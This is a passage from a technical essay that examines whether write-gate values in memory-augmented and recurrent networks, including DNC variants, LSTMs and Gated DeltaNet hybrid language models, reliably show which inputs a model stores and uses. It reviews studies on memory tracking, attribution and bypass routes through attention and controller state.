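| 3 | 1 | 0.125 v_1 + 0.25 v_2 + 0.5 v_3 | 0.125 v_1 + 0.25 v_2 + 0.5 v_3 |

At step 2, a third of the total weight belongs to the first item, although the plot shows no write at step 1. The equations do not empty the cache after a write, so step 3 writes the first two items again. If both writes go to the same slot and the network erases nothing, the slot holds 0.375 v_1 + 0.75 v_2 + 0.5 v_3. The second item has more weight than the third, even though their write gates were equal.

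An open write gate doesn't guarantee that the network stores the current item. With a cache gate of 0.95, only 5% of the current write vector enters the cache, and the rest of what the network writes comes from earlier steps.

Le and colleagues' patient plots show the write gate but not the cache gate, which also undermines their inference that the early-fusion version kept more information about the heart procedures. In late fusion the gate multiplies the write vector, but in early fusion it multiplies a blend of several write vectors. If v_1 and v_2 both have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the blend at step 2 has length 0.56. With a gate of 1, the early-fusion network would then store about as much as the late-fusion network with a gate of 0.56.

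### Writing on a schedule

Le, Tran and Venkatesh, who also developed the DMNC, later questioned whether a network should write to memory at every step. *Learning to Remember More with Less Memorization* (2019) argues that the controller's state already summarises the recent inputs, so writing each one separately wastes memory. A single write can store the summary of a whole stretch of inputs.

To decide when to write, they measure how much an input contributes to the controller's state by how strongly the state would respond to a small change in that input. They assume that this contribution shrinks by a factor λ with every further step. A write that closes a stretch of l steps then captures

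```
f(l) = 1 + λ + λ² + ... + λ^(l-1) = (1 - λ^l) / (1 - λ)
```

Each additional step in a stretch adds less than the one before, so the total is highest when all stretches are equally long. With D slots and T inputs, each stretch should be T/(D + 1) steps long. There are D + 1 stretches because the controller's final state covers the last one without a write.

For 50 inputs and four slots, this means writing every ten steps. With λ = 0.9, each of the five stretches captures 6.5 units, for a total of 32.6. If the network instead wrote at steps 46 to 49, the total would be 13.9.

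The researchers tested this on a task in which the network has to reproduce a sequence from memory. All the networks in the table are DNCs with four slots.

| Writing schedule | Accuracy, 50 inputs (%) | Accuracy, 100 inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.0 | 44.2 |
| Random steps | 47.6 | 37.0 |
| Equal intervals | 97.7 | 69.3 |

Random schedules with about as many writes did worse than writing at every step, so the gain came from the spacing and not just from writing less often.

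The theory assumes that all inputs are equally important. For tasks where some inputs matter more, Le and colleagues added a cache of the network's recent states, and the network uses attention to choose among them at each scheduled write. One such task was to report the larger number in each neighbouring pair. With 50 inputs, accuracy was 59.5% for the ordinary DNC, 71.7% with writes at equal intervals and 82.3% with the cache.

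A gate plot for a network that writes every ten steps would be easy to misread. A high gate at step 20 would apply to a summary of inputs 11 to 20, and the network would write at that step whether or not input 20 mattered. Le and colleagues nevertheless plot the gate at steps where the network does not write, on the grounds that it reflects the weight the controller gives to each step. The network stores nothing at those steps, whatever the gate value.

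Le and colleagues' plots for the task with pairs also bear on the DMNC, whose memories are of the DNC type. In this task the network should write the larger numbers and ignore the smaller ones, so the right pattern is known in advance. They report that the ordinary DNC's write gate did not discriminate reasonably between the inputs, while the version with the cache learned to ignore irrelevant steps. These are example plots from small networks, but they show that a DNC can get many answers right even when its write gate doesn't pick out the inputs that matter.

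### What a write contains in a language model

Gated DeltaNet models mix information from neighbouring tokens before writing to memory. Gangavarapu and colleagues describe a short convolution, a weighted blend of these tokens, that the models apply to queries, keys and values, and note that this local mixing is critical for recalling information from the text. Above the first layer, the inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, including attention layers that can bring in information from anywhere earlier in the text. A write at the word "attack" in a middle layer may therefore hold information from a sentence several pages back.

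In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) examined the content of individual writes by training a dictionary of typical writes for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has 0.8 billion parameters. One entry occurs at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another on fragments of newly introduced names. To test the entries, Young replaced a single write with the best-matching entry. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this changed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did.

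A dictionary entry, unlike a gate value, describes the kind of content in a write. But the same procedure in a model with 4 billion parameters beat deletion in only 48% of 600 tests, no better than chance. And when Young repeated the training with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the entries reappeared, so any one entry is an unreliable basis for an explanation.

Tracing a write back to its inputs requires a different method. *DeltaTrace* (2026) follows contributions to an output backwards through the memory updates of Gated DeltaNet. At each update, it passes them to the value, the key and both gates, then back through the earlier layers to the input tokens. It can therefore credit a write at one token to the earlier tokens that supplied its content.

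### Which gate plots satisfy premise 1

A gate plot would satisfy premise 1 exactly if the network stored each input's own vector, scaled to a fixed length, in a separate, empty slot. The gate would then equal the amount stored, and the stored content could only be about that input. None of the networks above meets all these conditions, so their gate plots need to be shown alongside other quantities.

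| Network | What the gate multiplies | What to plot beside the gate |
|---|---|---|
| DNC, late-fusion DMNC | The write vector, spread over the slots | The length of the vector each slot receives, and how much the step erased |
| Early-fusion DMNC | The cache | The same, and each earlier item's share of the cache |
| LSTM | Candidate content, with a separate gate for each unit | The gated content of each unit, and the length of the input vector |
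| DNC with scheduled writing | A summary of a stretch of inputs | The steps at which writes took place, and each input's share of the summary |
| Gated DeltaNet | A correction to the memory | The length of the gated correction in each head, and the tokens that supplied its content |

An explanation can report the amount written with little extra computation, because the network computes all the necessary vectors whenever it computes the gate. Someone with access to the model can also check, over many examples, whether the gate value and the length of the written vector rank inputs in the same order. If they nearly always do, the gate alone is an acceptable measure of amount for that model.

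Working out what was stored takes more work than reading the gate value. One option is to apply Le and colleagues' measure of contribution to the write vector, measuring how strongly the vector would respond to a small change in each input so far. This can miss an input's influence, because a gate close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes even when a large change would flip it. It also complicates the plot. For a patient with ten diagnoses, the ten gate values would become 55 numbers, one for each pairing of a write with the same or an earlier diagnosis.

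## Whether stored information is read and used

A network can store an input and never use it. Premise 2 holds only if the network later reads what it stored and this affects the output. The write gate measures neither, because the network computes it before it computes the query. Training rewards a network for storing what it will need, so high gate values may correlate with later use, but this has to be checked for each model. Anyone with access to the model can check it, because the model's equations determine what happens to stored information afterwards.

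### What one write contributes to a later output

At step s, a head of Gated DeltaNet adds the product beta_s v_s k_s^T to its memory. Every later forget gate shrinks this addition. At step t, the query retrieves it in proportion to how well it matches the stored key. The model scales keys and queries to length 1, so the match k_s · q_t is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. What comes out is a multiple of the value v_s, which affects a possible next word only as far as it points in a direction that raises or lowers that word's score. If u is the direction that raises it, the contribution of the write is

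```
beta_s  x  (alpha_(s+1) ... alpha_t)  x  (k_s · q_t)  x  (u · v_s)
```

or write gate, times surviving share, times match, times alignment. Two invented writes show how little the gate may reveal.

| | Write A | Write B |
|---|---|---|
| Write gate | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Share that survives the later forget gates | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Match between stored key and query | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Alignment with the output | 1 | 1 |
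| Contribution | 0.009 | 0.144 |

Write B matters 16 times as much as write A, although its gate value is less than a quarter of A's. The surviving shares are plausible, since a forget gate of 0.97 at every step leaves 91% of a write after three tokens and 5% after 98. Each write also has only one gate value, but its contribution differs for every later query, so it can matter for one word and be irrelevant to the next. If the alignment is negative, the write lowers the word's score.

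The formula leaves out erasing. Each later write at a step r also removes part of what the memory returns for its own key, which changes the key under which the earlier content is stored:

```
k_s  becomes  k_s - beta_r (k_s · k_r) k_r
```

If the two keys are unrelated, the later write leaves the earlier content unchanged. If they are identical and the later write gate is 0.9, a tenth of the earlier content remains. If the keys have a match of 0.5 and the gate is the same, a query equal to the later key matches the earlier content at 0.05 instead of 0.5, while a query equal to the original key still matches it at 0.775. A high gate at one token can therefore reduce the contribution of an earlier token, and a gate plot doesn't show this reduction.

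With the erase term included, the calculation gives each write's exact contribution to the vector that the head retrieves. If the memory starts empty, these contributions add up to that vector. The alignment is only an approximation, because the model normalises the retrieved vector, multiplies it by an output gate and passes it through the remaining layers. If the output gate is near zero, almost none of the retrieved vector reaches those layers, whatever the values of the write gates.

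Later layers can also use a stored value indirectly. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the recurrent layers of hybrid language models help construct the query that attention layers use to look up earlier tokens. A stored value could therefore lead the model to a word without aligning with that word, by changing which token an attention layer retrieves. The paper also reports that larger models construct the query over several blocks of layers, which makes it harder to attribute a prediction to a single write.

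A similar formula holds for each slot in the DNC, with the write weighting replacing the write gate and the read weighting replacing the match. The DNC has no forget gate, so stored content shrinks only when a later write erases part of its slot. A diagnosis stored with a gate of 0.9 contributes almost nothing if the network clears the slot two steps later, or if the final read goes to other slots.

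### Swapping and deleting writes in Qwen3.5

Young tested a version of this formula in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, using the dictionary of typical writes described above. Each dictionary entry is a product of two vectors, like the model's own writes, so it can replace one. Young built the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few entries at a time (here 32 out of 2,048). The input was the memory of a single head while the model read 5,000 passages from the web. In the head Young studied most closely, 316 of the entries were in use.

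The swap test compared inserting the best-matching entry with deleting the write and with inserting a random entry at the same strength. The table gives the median divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones, where 0 means they are identical.

| Layer | Matching entry | Write deleted | Random entry | Matching entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
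| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

Together, these rates give the 92.4% of 4,851 positions reported earlier. But deletion is a weak test. In layer 9, replacing an entry with a typical one still changed the model's top choice for the next token at about 40% of positions, compared with about two thirds after a deletion.

The deletions bear more directly on premise 2 because they suggest that the model uses what this head stores, though how much it uses is unclear. In another experiment on the same head, Young deleted every write associated with the entries that most resemble the model's own writes. Across 20 passages, the prediction error rose by only 0.005 bits per token, while random writes of the same size raised it by 0.226. Such a small increase is hard to reconcile with a median divergence of 1.09 after deleting a single write.

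Young's formula for the change in a token's score multiplies the surviving share, the match and the alignment. Young omits the erase term, reasoning that most later keys are nearly unrelated to the entry's key. Young reports a median R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. In the main text, Young describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but reports in the appendix fitting a number for every combination of prompt, entry and token. With so many fitted numbers, a close fit is weak evidence for the formula. The formula also fits well only for the model's most likely tokens. For the token ranked 50th, R² was about 0.05.

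In a stricter test, Young used the formula to choose writes that should raise the score of a given token, and inserted them at single positions in 2,000 trials. The score moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between the predicted and measured changes was only 0.16. The formula therefore predicted fairly well whether a write supports or opposes a token, but it poorly predicted the size of the effect, which is needed to rank inputs by importance.

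Larger edits changed the generated text. When Young inserted a chosen write at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal size, tokens initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th always appeared in the next 20 tokens, compared with a third of the time without the edit. Tokens initially ranked below about 10,000th never appeared. Edits at normal size had much smaller effects. Removing one entry's write at 150 positions lowered the probability of the token it most favoured by a median of 11%, but that token had ranked around 68,000th, so the generated text would have been the same.

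Young also looked for the heads that read these writes and named one for each of three entries. One of these heads is in layer 5, which the model computes before layer 9, where the writes happen, so that head cannot be reading them.

The results did not carry over well to other models:

- **Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters.** The formula failed along with the swaps, with an R² of −0.05, slightly worse than always predicting the average effect. The dictionary had reconstructed this model's memory more accurately than the smaller model's.
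- **Mamba-2.** Swaps beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions, but the formula failed (R² of −0.07), and inserting chosen writes did not make the target tokens more likely to appear in 3,600 trials.
- **DeltaNet, which has no forget gate.** The best-aligned entries were almost identical in direction to the model's own writes, but swaps beat deletion only 48.3% of the time. Young's explanation is that without forgetting, the memory reflects the whole history of writes and not mainly the latest one.

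An entry can therefore resemble one of the model's writes without functioning as one. The 11% drop may also be specific to one dictionary, since so few entries reappear after retraining.

### Memory tracking in a simplified DNC

Much of this uncertainty arises because all the writes share one matrix. If the memory has separate slots, researchers can record where the network wrote each input and where it later read. La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2020) developed this method, called memory tracking, in *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*.

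They first had to simplify the DNC. The ordinary DNC can write to a slot because its content resembles the new item, so several facts about the same person may end up in one slot. A read from that slot could then refer to any of them. La Rosa and colleagues removed this option, and the write weighting became

```
w = g_w a
```

where the allocation weighting a favours unused slots. They also removed the record of the order of writes, which slowed down training and reduced accuracy, so the network finds slots to read by content alone. La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021) describe one more change in *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*. The simplified controller no longer receives what it read at the previous step, so a new write can't pick up content from older slots that way.

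These changes keep the surviving share close to 1 for every write while free slots remain. La Rosa (2024) explains in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* that the network starts to overwrite the earliest items once the memory is full, so he recommends a memory large enough to avoid this.

One of the tasks was the Story Cloze Test, in which the network reads a story of four sentences, called premises, and chooses between two endings. Memory tracking ranks the premises as follows:

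1. While the network reads the story, record for each word the slots whose write weighting is above the average for that step.
2. While the network processes the ending it chose, record at each step the slots with the highest read weightings, for example the top ten.
3. Match each of these slots to the word stored there.
4. Count the matches for each premise and rank the premises by their counts.

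In a blog post with the same title as the first paper, La Rosa (2020) gives a small example with one word per slot. Premise 1 occupies slots 1 to 3, premise 2 occupies slots 4 and 5, premise 3 occupies slot 6, and premise 4 occupies slots 7 and 8. If the network reads slots 2, 3, 5, 1, 5 and 7, premise 1 gets three readings, premise 2 gets two, premise 4 gets one and premise 3 gets none. The procedure doesn't adjust for length, so longer premises have an advantage because they occupy more slots.

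The value of the write gate does not affect step 1. The gate multiplies every entry of the write weighting by the same number, which scales the average equally, so the same entries remain above average. A word stored with a gate of 0.05 leaves the same record as a word stored with a gate of 0.95. The gate also has little effect on how easily the network finds the word again, because the search compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. However, the gate does affect how much the network retrieves. A slot written with a low gate value adds little to the read vector even when its read weighting is high, but it still counts as a full reading.

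### Checking the tracked readings

La Rosa and colleagues first tried the method on a task with a known answer. In their version of the T-maze, an agent walks down a corridor of 25 steps, sees a symbol at each one, and must turn north or south at the end. Only one symbol gives the right direction, and a number at the start identifies its step. The researchers checked whether the memory of this step was among the two slots the agent read most at the junction. They allowed two because the agent might also need the number from the start.

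Over ten training runs, the match rate rose together with the agent's reward and was always at least 60%. Two steps picked at random out of 25 would include the right one 8% of the time. The readings therefore usually pick out the relevant step. La Rosa and colleagues attribute some of the misses to the network relying on the controller's state instead of its memory.

The Story Cloze Test doesn't identify which premise matters for choosing the ending, so the researchers gave the network a single premise and checked whether it chose the same ending as it had with the full story. The network chose the correct ending for 72.1% of the test stories, the same as an earlier LSTM with four times as many units. The table gives averages over ten runs.

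| Premise given alone | Same choice, training set (%) | Development set (%) | Test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 66.0 | 73.3 | 63.8 |
| Random | 57.5 | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| Lowest-ranked | 51.3 | 53.3 | 53.6 |

With two endings, a network that guessed would repeat its earlier choice half the time. On the test set, a network given only the top-ranked premise beats that rate by 13.8 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for a random premise and 3.6 for the lowest-ranked. If a premise either settles the choice or leaves the network guessing, the top-ranked premise settled it in about 28% of stories, a random one in 11% and the lowest-ranked in 7%. The ranking is informative, but La Rosa and colleagues' claim that the top premises are sufficient to reproduce the prediction holds for only a minority of stories.

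Even 50% may be too low a baseline, because a network that prefers one ending regardless of the premises will often repeat its choice. La Rosa later ran the same test on an untrained network, which repeated its choice 56% of the time with the top-ranked premise and 55% with the lowest-ranked. The gap between the two premises nearly disappears without training, which is reassuring, but the trained network's 63.8% is only about eight points above the untrained network's 56%.

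La Rosa and colleagues compared their ranking only with a random choice, so it also needs a comparison with simpler rules. Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*, found that their model chose the right ending more often when given only the last premise than when given all four. Always picking the last premise might therefore do as well as memory tracking.

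One of their examples shows that a network can read a premise often without depending on it. In the story, a woman plays a video game online, meets a boy there, talks to him every day and falls in love, and then meets him in person. The four premises received 4%, 21%, 36% and 39% of the readings, and the network gave the happy ending a probability of 89%. The researchers then rewrote the premises and ran the network again.

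| Premise rewritten | Share of readings | Probability of the happy ending |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 89% |
| Second (she played another game) | 21% | 89% |
| Third (they never talked again) | 36% | 78% |
| Fourth (they never met in person) | 39% | 61% |
| Third and fourth | 75% | 37% |

The order of the two most-read premises is right, and changing both reverses the choice. But rewriting the second premise, which received a fifth of the readings, made no difference. The rewritten sentence still mentions a game, so the premise may still have had some influence, but the detail about meeting a boy clearly did not matter.

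In a more extreme case, La Rosa trained a network on stories with shuffled labels. The top-ranked premise, which the network read most, reproduced its choice only 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for the lowest-ranked premise. His explanation is that such a network learns to choose the ending that least resembles what it reads from memory.

The results also depend on which slots the method records. On the development set, recording only the most-read slot at each step gave 75.6% for the top-ranked premise and 60.0% for the lowest-ranked. Recording 25 slots gave 71.1% and 40.0%. Recording every slot with an above-median read weighting reversed the order, giving 40.0% for the top-ranked premise and 48.9% for the lowest-ranked. The researchers know of no general rule for choosing which slots to record, and recommend using a development set or knowledge of the task.

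Memory tracking is less reliable for single words than for sentences. La Rosa found that later steps, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence, can get the highest scores. The controller's state at the full stop contains the words before it, so the network can retrieve the whole sentence from that slot.

### Tracing an output back through the gates

Memory tracking needs separate slots. La Rosa and colleagues rule out using it on an LSTM, whose state merges many steps. Gated DeltaNet has the same problem. *TokenGate* (2026), which describes a method for saving memory by discarding unimportant tokens, notes that individual tokens cannot be removed from a Gated DeltaNet layer's memory.

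*DeltaTrace* solves this by calculation. It runs the model twice on a response the model has already given, once with the original prompt and once with an end-of-sequence marker in place of each prompt token under study. It then works backwards from the output to divide the difference in the response's log-probability among the prompt tokens.

At each operation, the method splits the change in the result between the operation's inputs. For example, one operation multiplies the correction by the write gate. Suppose the gate is 0.9 and the correction is 6 in the original run, while in the masked run they are 0.5 and 2. The amount written differs by 5.4 − 1.0 = 4.4. *DeltaTrace* attributes to the gate its change times the average correction, 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and to the correction its change times the average gate, 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. Ordinary gradients from the original run would give 2.4 and 3.6,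 which add up to 6.0, more than the actual difference.

The gate's share then passes to whatever determined the gate's value. The correction's share passes to the new value and to what the memory returned for the key. The memory's own share goes back to the previous step, with part of it going to the forget gate. The shares that reach the prompt tokens reflect every factor in the contribution formula, the erase term, and all the other layers. The token scores add up to the measured difference, and a negative score means the token made the response less likely.

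A write gate with a high value can still have a share of zero. If the gate is 0.9 in both runs, the credit goes to the content that changed, even though everything the head stores at that token passes through the gate.

The scores add up, but this does not show that each one is correct. The method divides a joint effect equally by convention, and other divisions would give the same total. The method also masks all the tokens together, so a token's score is not the effect of removing that token alone. If two sentences in the prompt each contain the answer, the method may split the score between them, even though deleting either one would change little.

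The tests covered 1,243 examples from 13 tasks, including retrieving facts from long texts and combining several facts. The deletion test masks the highest-scoring tokens in 20 steps and tracks how quickly the response loses probability. A lower score is better because it means the method found the important tokens early. Recall measures how much of the known evidence is among the top-scoring tokens. For HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, recall is the share of questions for which the method found all the required facts. The table compares *DeltaTrace* with FlashTrace, an earlier method, on the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B.

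| Task | Recall, FlashTrace (%) | Recall, DeltaTrace (%) | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 58.3 | 95.8 | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Following a variable through two assignments | 67.8 | 94.2 | 0.151 | 0.110 |
| Finding one key's two values | 60.5 | 83.5 | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Finding the values of eight keys | 10.7 | 14.6 | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Mathematics problems | – | – | 0.378 | 0.264 |

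*DeltaTrace* had the better deletion score on 9 of the 13 tasks. On a related measure, which also checks whether the probability falls in proportion to the scores, it did better on 12. Its recall was higher on all 11 tasks with known evidence. Unlike the recall measure, the deletion test favours *DeltaTrace* somewhat, because it masks tokens with the same marker that the method uses for its comparison run.

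These results are for the whole model, so a token's score combines what passed through the attention layers with what passed through the recurrent memories. Testing a model without attention would isolate the memories, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained such models alongside their hybrids. The method could also test premise 2 directly, because it calculates how strongly the response depends on each write gate and each stored value as an intermediate step. Comparing these dependencies with the gate values over many texts would show how often the model later uses the stored content of the tokens with the highest gates.

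## How an input can affect the output without being written

Premise 3 fails if a network has a bypass route, a path from an input to the output that avoids the inspected memory. Most networks with write gates have more than one.

### The controller's own state

In the DMNC, the bypass is part of the output equation. Le and colleagues compute the drug probabilities as

```
y = sigmoid( f( r_1 W_1 + r_2 W_2 + [h_1, h_2] W_3 ) )
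```

Here r_1 and r_2 are what the decoder reads from the diagnosis and procedure memories, h_1 and h_2 are the final states of the two controllers, the W's are learned matrices, and f is a single-layer network. The write gates control what goes into the memories and so affect r_1 and r_2. But h_1 depends on every diagnosis the controller has read, regardless of the write gate's value at that step. Le and colleagues describe the memories as long-term knowledge and the final states as short-term information, and call both "crucial".

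Suppose that for aspirin the memory reads add 0.5 to the score and the final states add 1.0, for a total of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. Now suppose the record gains a diagnosis of gastrointestinal bleeding, the write gate at that step is 0, and the memory reads don't change. The controller still reads the code, which changes its final state, so the final states might now contribute −2.0 instead of 1.0. The total would fall to −1.5 and the probability to 18%, but the gate plot would show a zero for the diagnosis that lowered the probability.

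Le and colleagues do not report how much of the DMNC's score comes from each term. Their dual LSTM, which has only the final states, came close to the DMNC on the drug task but not on a synthetic task, which was to add the numbers of one list to those of another in reverse order. There the dual LSTM got 52.4% right and the late-fusion DMNC got 99.8%. A DMNC could still rely heavily on its memories for the drug task, since a network with a memory may learn to use it even where it could do the task without it.

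A diagnosis that never enters memory can also affect the recommendation through a related procedure, because the lists of diagnoses and procedures overlap. An LSTM that read only the diagnoses reached an AUC of 84.9, and one that read only the procedures reached 83.9, both close to the 85.8 for the two lists together.

Training can reduce the network's reliance on the controller's route. La Rosa and colleagues, for example, used dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, to force their simplified DNC to rely on its memory.

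### Two stores for the same fact

A network can also hold the same fact in several places, and the plotted gate controls only one of them. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear case of this in how an LSTM makes a verb agree with its subject. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to carry the plural from "boys" past the singular "car". The LSTM had two layers of 650 units and had learned only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The researchers counted a sentence as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

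They then set the activations of the 1,300 units to zero, one unit at a time. Two units stood out because removing unit 776 hurt performance only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 hurt it only when the subject was singular.

| Sentence | Accuracy, full network (%) | Without the unit for the subject's number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 |
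| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 |
| The boys most probably greet | 99.3 | Less than 10 points lower |
| The boys greet | 100 | Less than 10 points lower |

Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how a single unit could solve the hard sentences. For the singular unit, the solution is:

1. At the subject, the forget gate closes to clear the old content, and the input gate opens if the subject is singular.
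2. Between the subject and the verb, the input gate stays closed so that other nouns can't get in, and the forget gate stays open so that the content survives.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the unit influences the prediction.

Averaged over many sentences, the measured gates of both units followed this solution almost exactly, with the plural unit as a mirror image, except that the input gate was still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

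This is about as strong as evidence for a gate plot gets. The gates behave as the task requires, and removing the unit ruins performance on the sentences that need it. But the plot would still mislead readers about the short sentences. The network reads from left to right, so the gates of unit 776 have exactly the same values at "boys" in "the boys greet" as in "the boys near the car greet", even though the choice of verb depends on the unit in the longer sentence and hardly at all in the shorter one.

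For the short sentences, the network relies on other units, including ten that Lakretz and colleagues found to encode whether the most recent noun is singular or plural. Removing these ten, with or without the two long-range units, lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of the same size. The ten units lose the subject's number as soon as another noun appears, which is why the long-range units matter in the harder sentences.

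The two stores can also hold conflicting information. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the long-range units almost always held the right grammatical number, even when the network produced the wrong verb form, and they suspect interference from the short-range units. In such a case, the gate plot would show that the plural was stored, even though the network produced a singular verb.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, found the same gate dynamics in 19 of 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. Removing fewer than four units reduced every network to chance accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb. Removing more took accuracy below chance, so these networks default to the singular when the stored plural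 is gone. A singular verb can therefore come from this default rather than from a stored word.

The same study tested sentences in which one long dependency sits inside another, such as "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids". The long-range units are already in use for "son" when "girl" arrives, so Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the network would get the inner verb wrong. Its accuracy on such sentences did fall below chance. If the short-range units are responsible for these errors, the inner verb's number comes from "fathers", which the long-range units did not store.

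### Attention layers in hybrid language models

In hybrid language models, the attention layers are a more obvious second store, because they keep a key and a value for every token regardless of the recurrent layers' write gates. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested which store a model uses by letting it read a text, erasing either the recurrent memories or the attention layers' keys and values, and then asking a question. One task was to look up a word in a small dictionary, and another was to follow an instruction to answer only in a certain language.

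| Model | Task | Nothing erased (%) | Recurrent memories only (%) | Keys and values only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Look up a word | 100 | 0 | 94 |
| | Answer in the right language | 96 | 62 | 1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | Look up a word | 99 | 0 | 94 |
| | Answer in the right language | 94 | 77 | 0 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | Look up a word | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| | Answer in the right language | 97 | 72 | 1 |

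Once the question arrives, these models hardly need their recurrent memories to recall exact facts, but they do need them to follow the language instruction. With only its keys and values, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the language it was supposed to use, but it answered in English. A write-gate plot is therefore more likely to explain why a model replied in French than why it gave a particular value from a table.

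Erasing half of what a model remembers puts it in a state that never occurs in normal use, which could cause some of the failures. To check, Afendulev and colleagues combined the keys and values from one text with the recurrent memories from another. The two texts had different language instructions, and their dictionaries had different words under the same key. Qwen3.5-9B's answer always used the word from the text that supplied the keys and values, and the language from the text that supplied the recurrent memories.

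The recurrent memories seem to keep something closer to the gist. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B read lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and was asked whether related words such as "sleep" were on them. With only its recurrent memories, it wrongly answered yes for 89% of the related words, but for 1% of unrelated ones.

In these experiments, the attention layers computed their keys and values while the recurrent layers were working normally, so the write gates may have helped produce those keys and values. *Who Asks, Who Answers* partly addresses this by switching off blocks of three recurrent layers from the start, again on a dictionary task. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, this is equivalent to holding every write gate at 0, since a memory that starts empty and is never written to returns nothing.

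In Qwen3.5-9B, switching off the first block cut accuracy from 100% to 1%. Replacing it with a fixed linear function of each token brought accuracy back to 100%, so for this task the block re-encodes tokens and doesn't need to store information about earlier ones. Switching off layers 16 to 18 left accuracy at 100%. In the attention layer directly after them, attention to the right dictionary entry fell from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers recovered the answer. In the 0.8-billion-parameter version, switching off the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13%.

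Layers 16 to 18 do matter in the larger model. Replacing their output at the last token with their output from a prompt about a different dictionary entry made the model give the other prompt's answer in 99% of cases. These layers normally steer the lookup, and other layers make up for them only when they are missing. A gate may therefore normally affect the answer even if closing it changes nothing.

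The recurrent memories of some hybrids also hold facts that later layers can look up. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) used stories in which, for example, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and asked where the ball is. In the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, they replaced the memories with those from a story that put Alice in the kitchen. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" by between 1.3 and 2.7, but it did not change the top answer, because attention had already put "garden" well ahead. When they left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the new memories changed the top answer more often, in an additional 22% of stories for the model with the largest effect. The four hybrids use Mamba-2, which has no separate write gate, so the result may not carry over to Gated DeltaNet. It suggests,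 though, that a fact can affect the output through attention and recurrent memory at once, with attention usually having the larger effect.

### Gates that pass on information

Even in a network with a single store, an input can act by changing the gates at later steps. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, show how much of an LSTM's work happens this way. If the state s starts at zero, repeated substitution turns the LSTM's update into a weighted sum over all steps so far:

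```
s_t = w_1 * u_1 + w_2 * u_2 + ... + w_t * u_t
w_j = i_j * f_(j+1) * ... * f_t
```

The weight of step j is its input gate multiplied by every later forget gate. In an ordinary LSTM, the candidate content u_j also depends on earlier inputs. Levy and colleagues removed this dependence, so that u_j came from input j alone and context could enter only through the gates. In a stricter version, they also computed the gates from the current input alone. For comparison, they also removed the gates and the memory cell, which leaves a simple recurrent network.

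| Task and measure | LSTM | Content from current input only | Content and gates from current input only | No gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, perplexity (lower is better) | 83.9 | 80.5 | 83.3 | 140.9 |
| Answering questions, F1 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 66.5 |
| Parsing sentences, correct links (%) | 90.6 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| Translating, BLEU | 38.2 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 26.5 |

The network does about as well as a full LSTM when context enters only through the gates. The gates are therefore a large part of the computation, and a gate value at one word can depend on all the words before it.

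Suppose an LSTM reads "gastrointestinal bleeding" with an input gate of 0.1 and stores a trace of 0.1 in its state. A connection with a weight of −30 runs from this trace to the input gate for the next diagnosis, "heart attack". The trace lowers that gate's raw score from 2.2 to −0.8, which lowers the gate from 0.90 to 0.31. If the network then fails to recommend aspirin, the bleeding is the reason. But the gate plot shows a low value for the bleeding and a fairly low value for the heart attack, so a reader would probably conclude that the network ignored both.

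Computing the gates from the current input alone closes this route, but it can hurt performance, depending on the task. The stricter version did no worse on parsing, but it raised perplexity from 78.8 to 82.9 in a larger language model. Gated DeltaNet also seems to compute its gates from the current token's vector alone, but above the first layer that vector already contains earlier context. Mia and Amini point out that changing the forget gates in one layer changes the inputs to every later layer, and therefore the write gates, keys and values there.

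### What sets the gate

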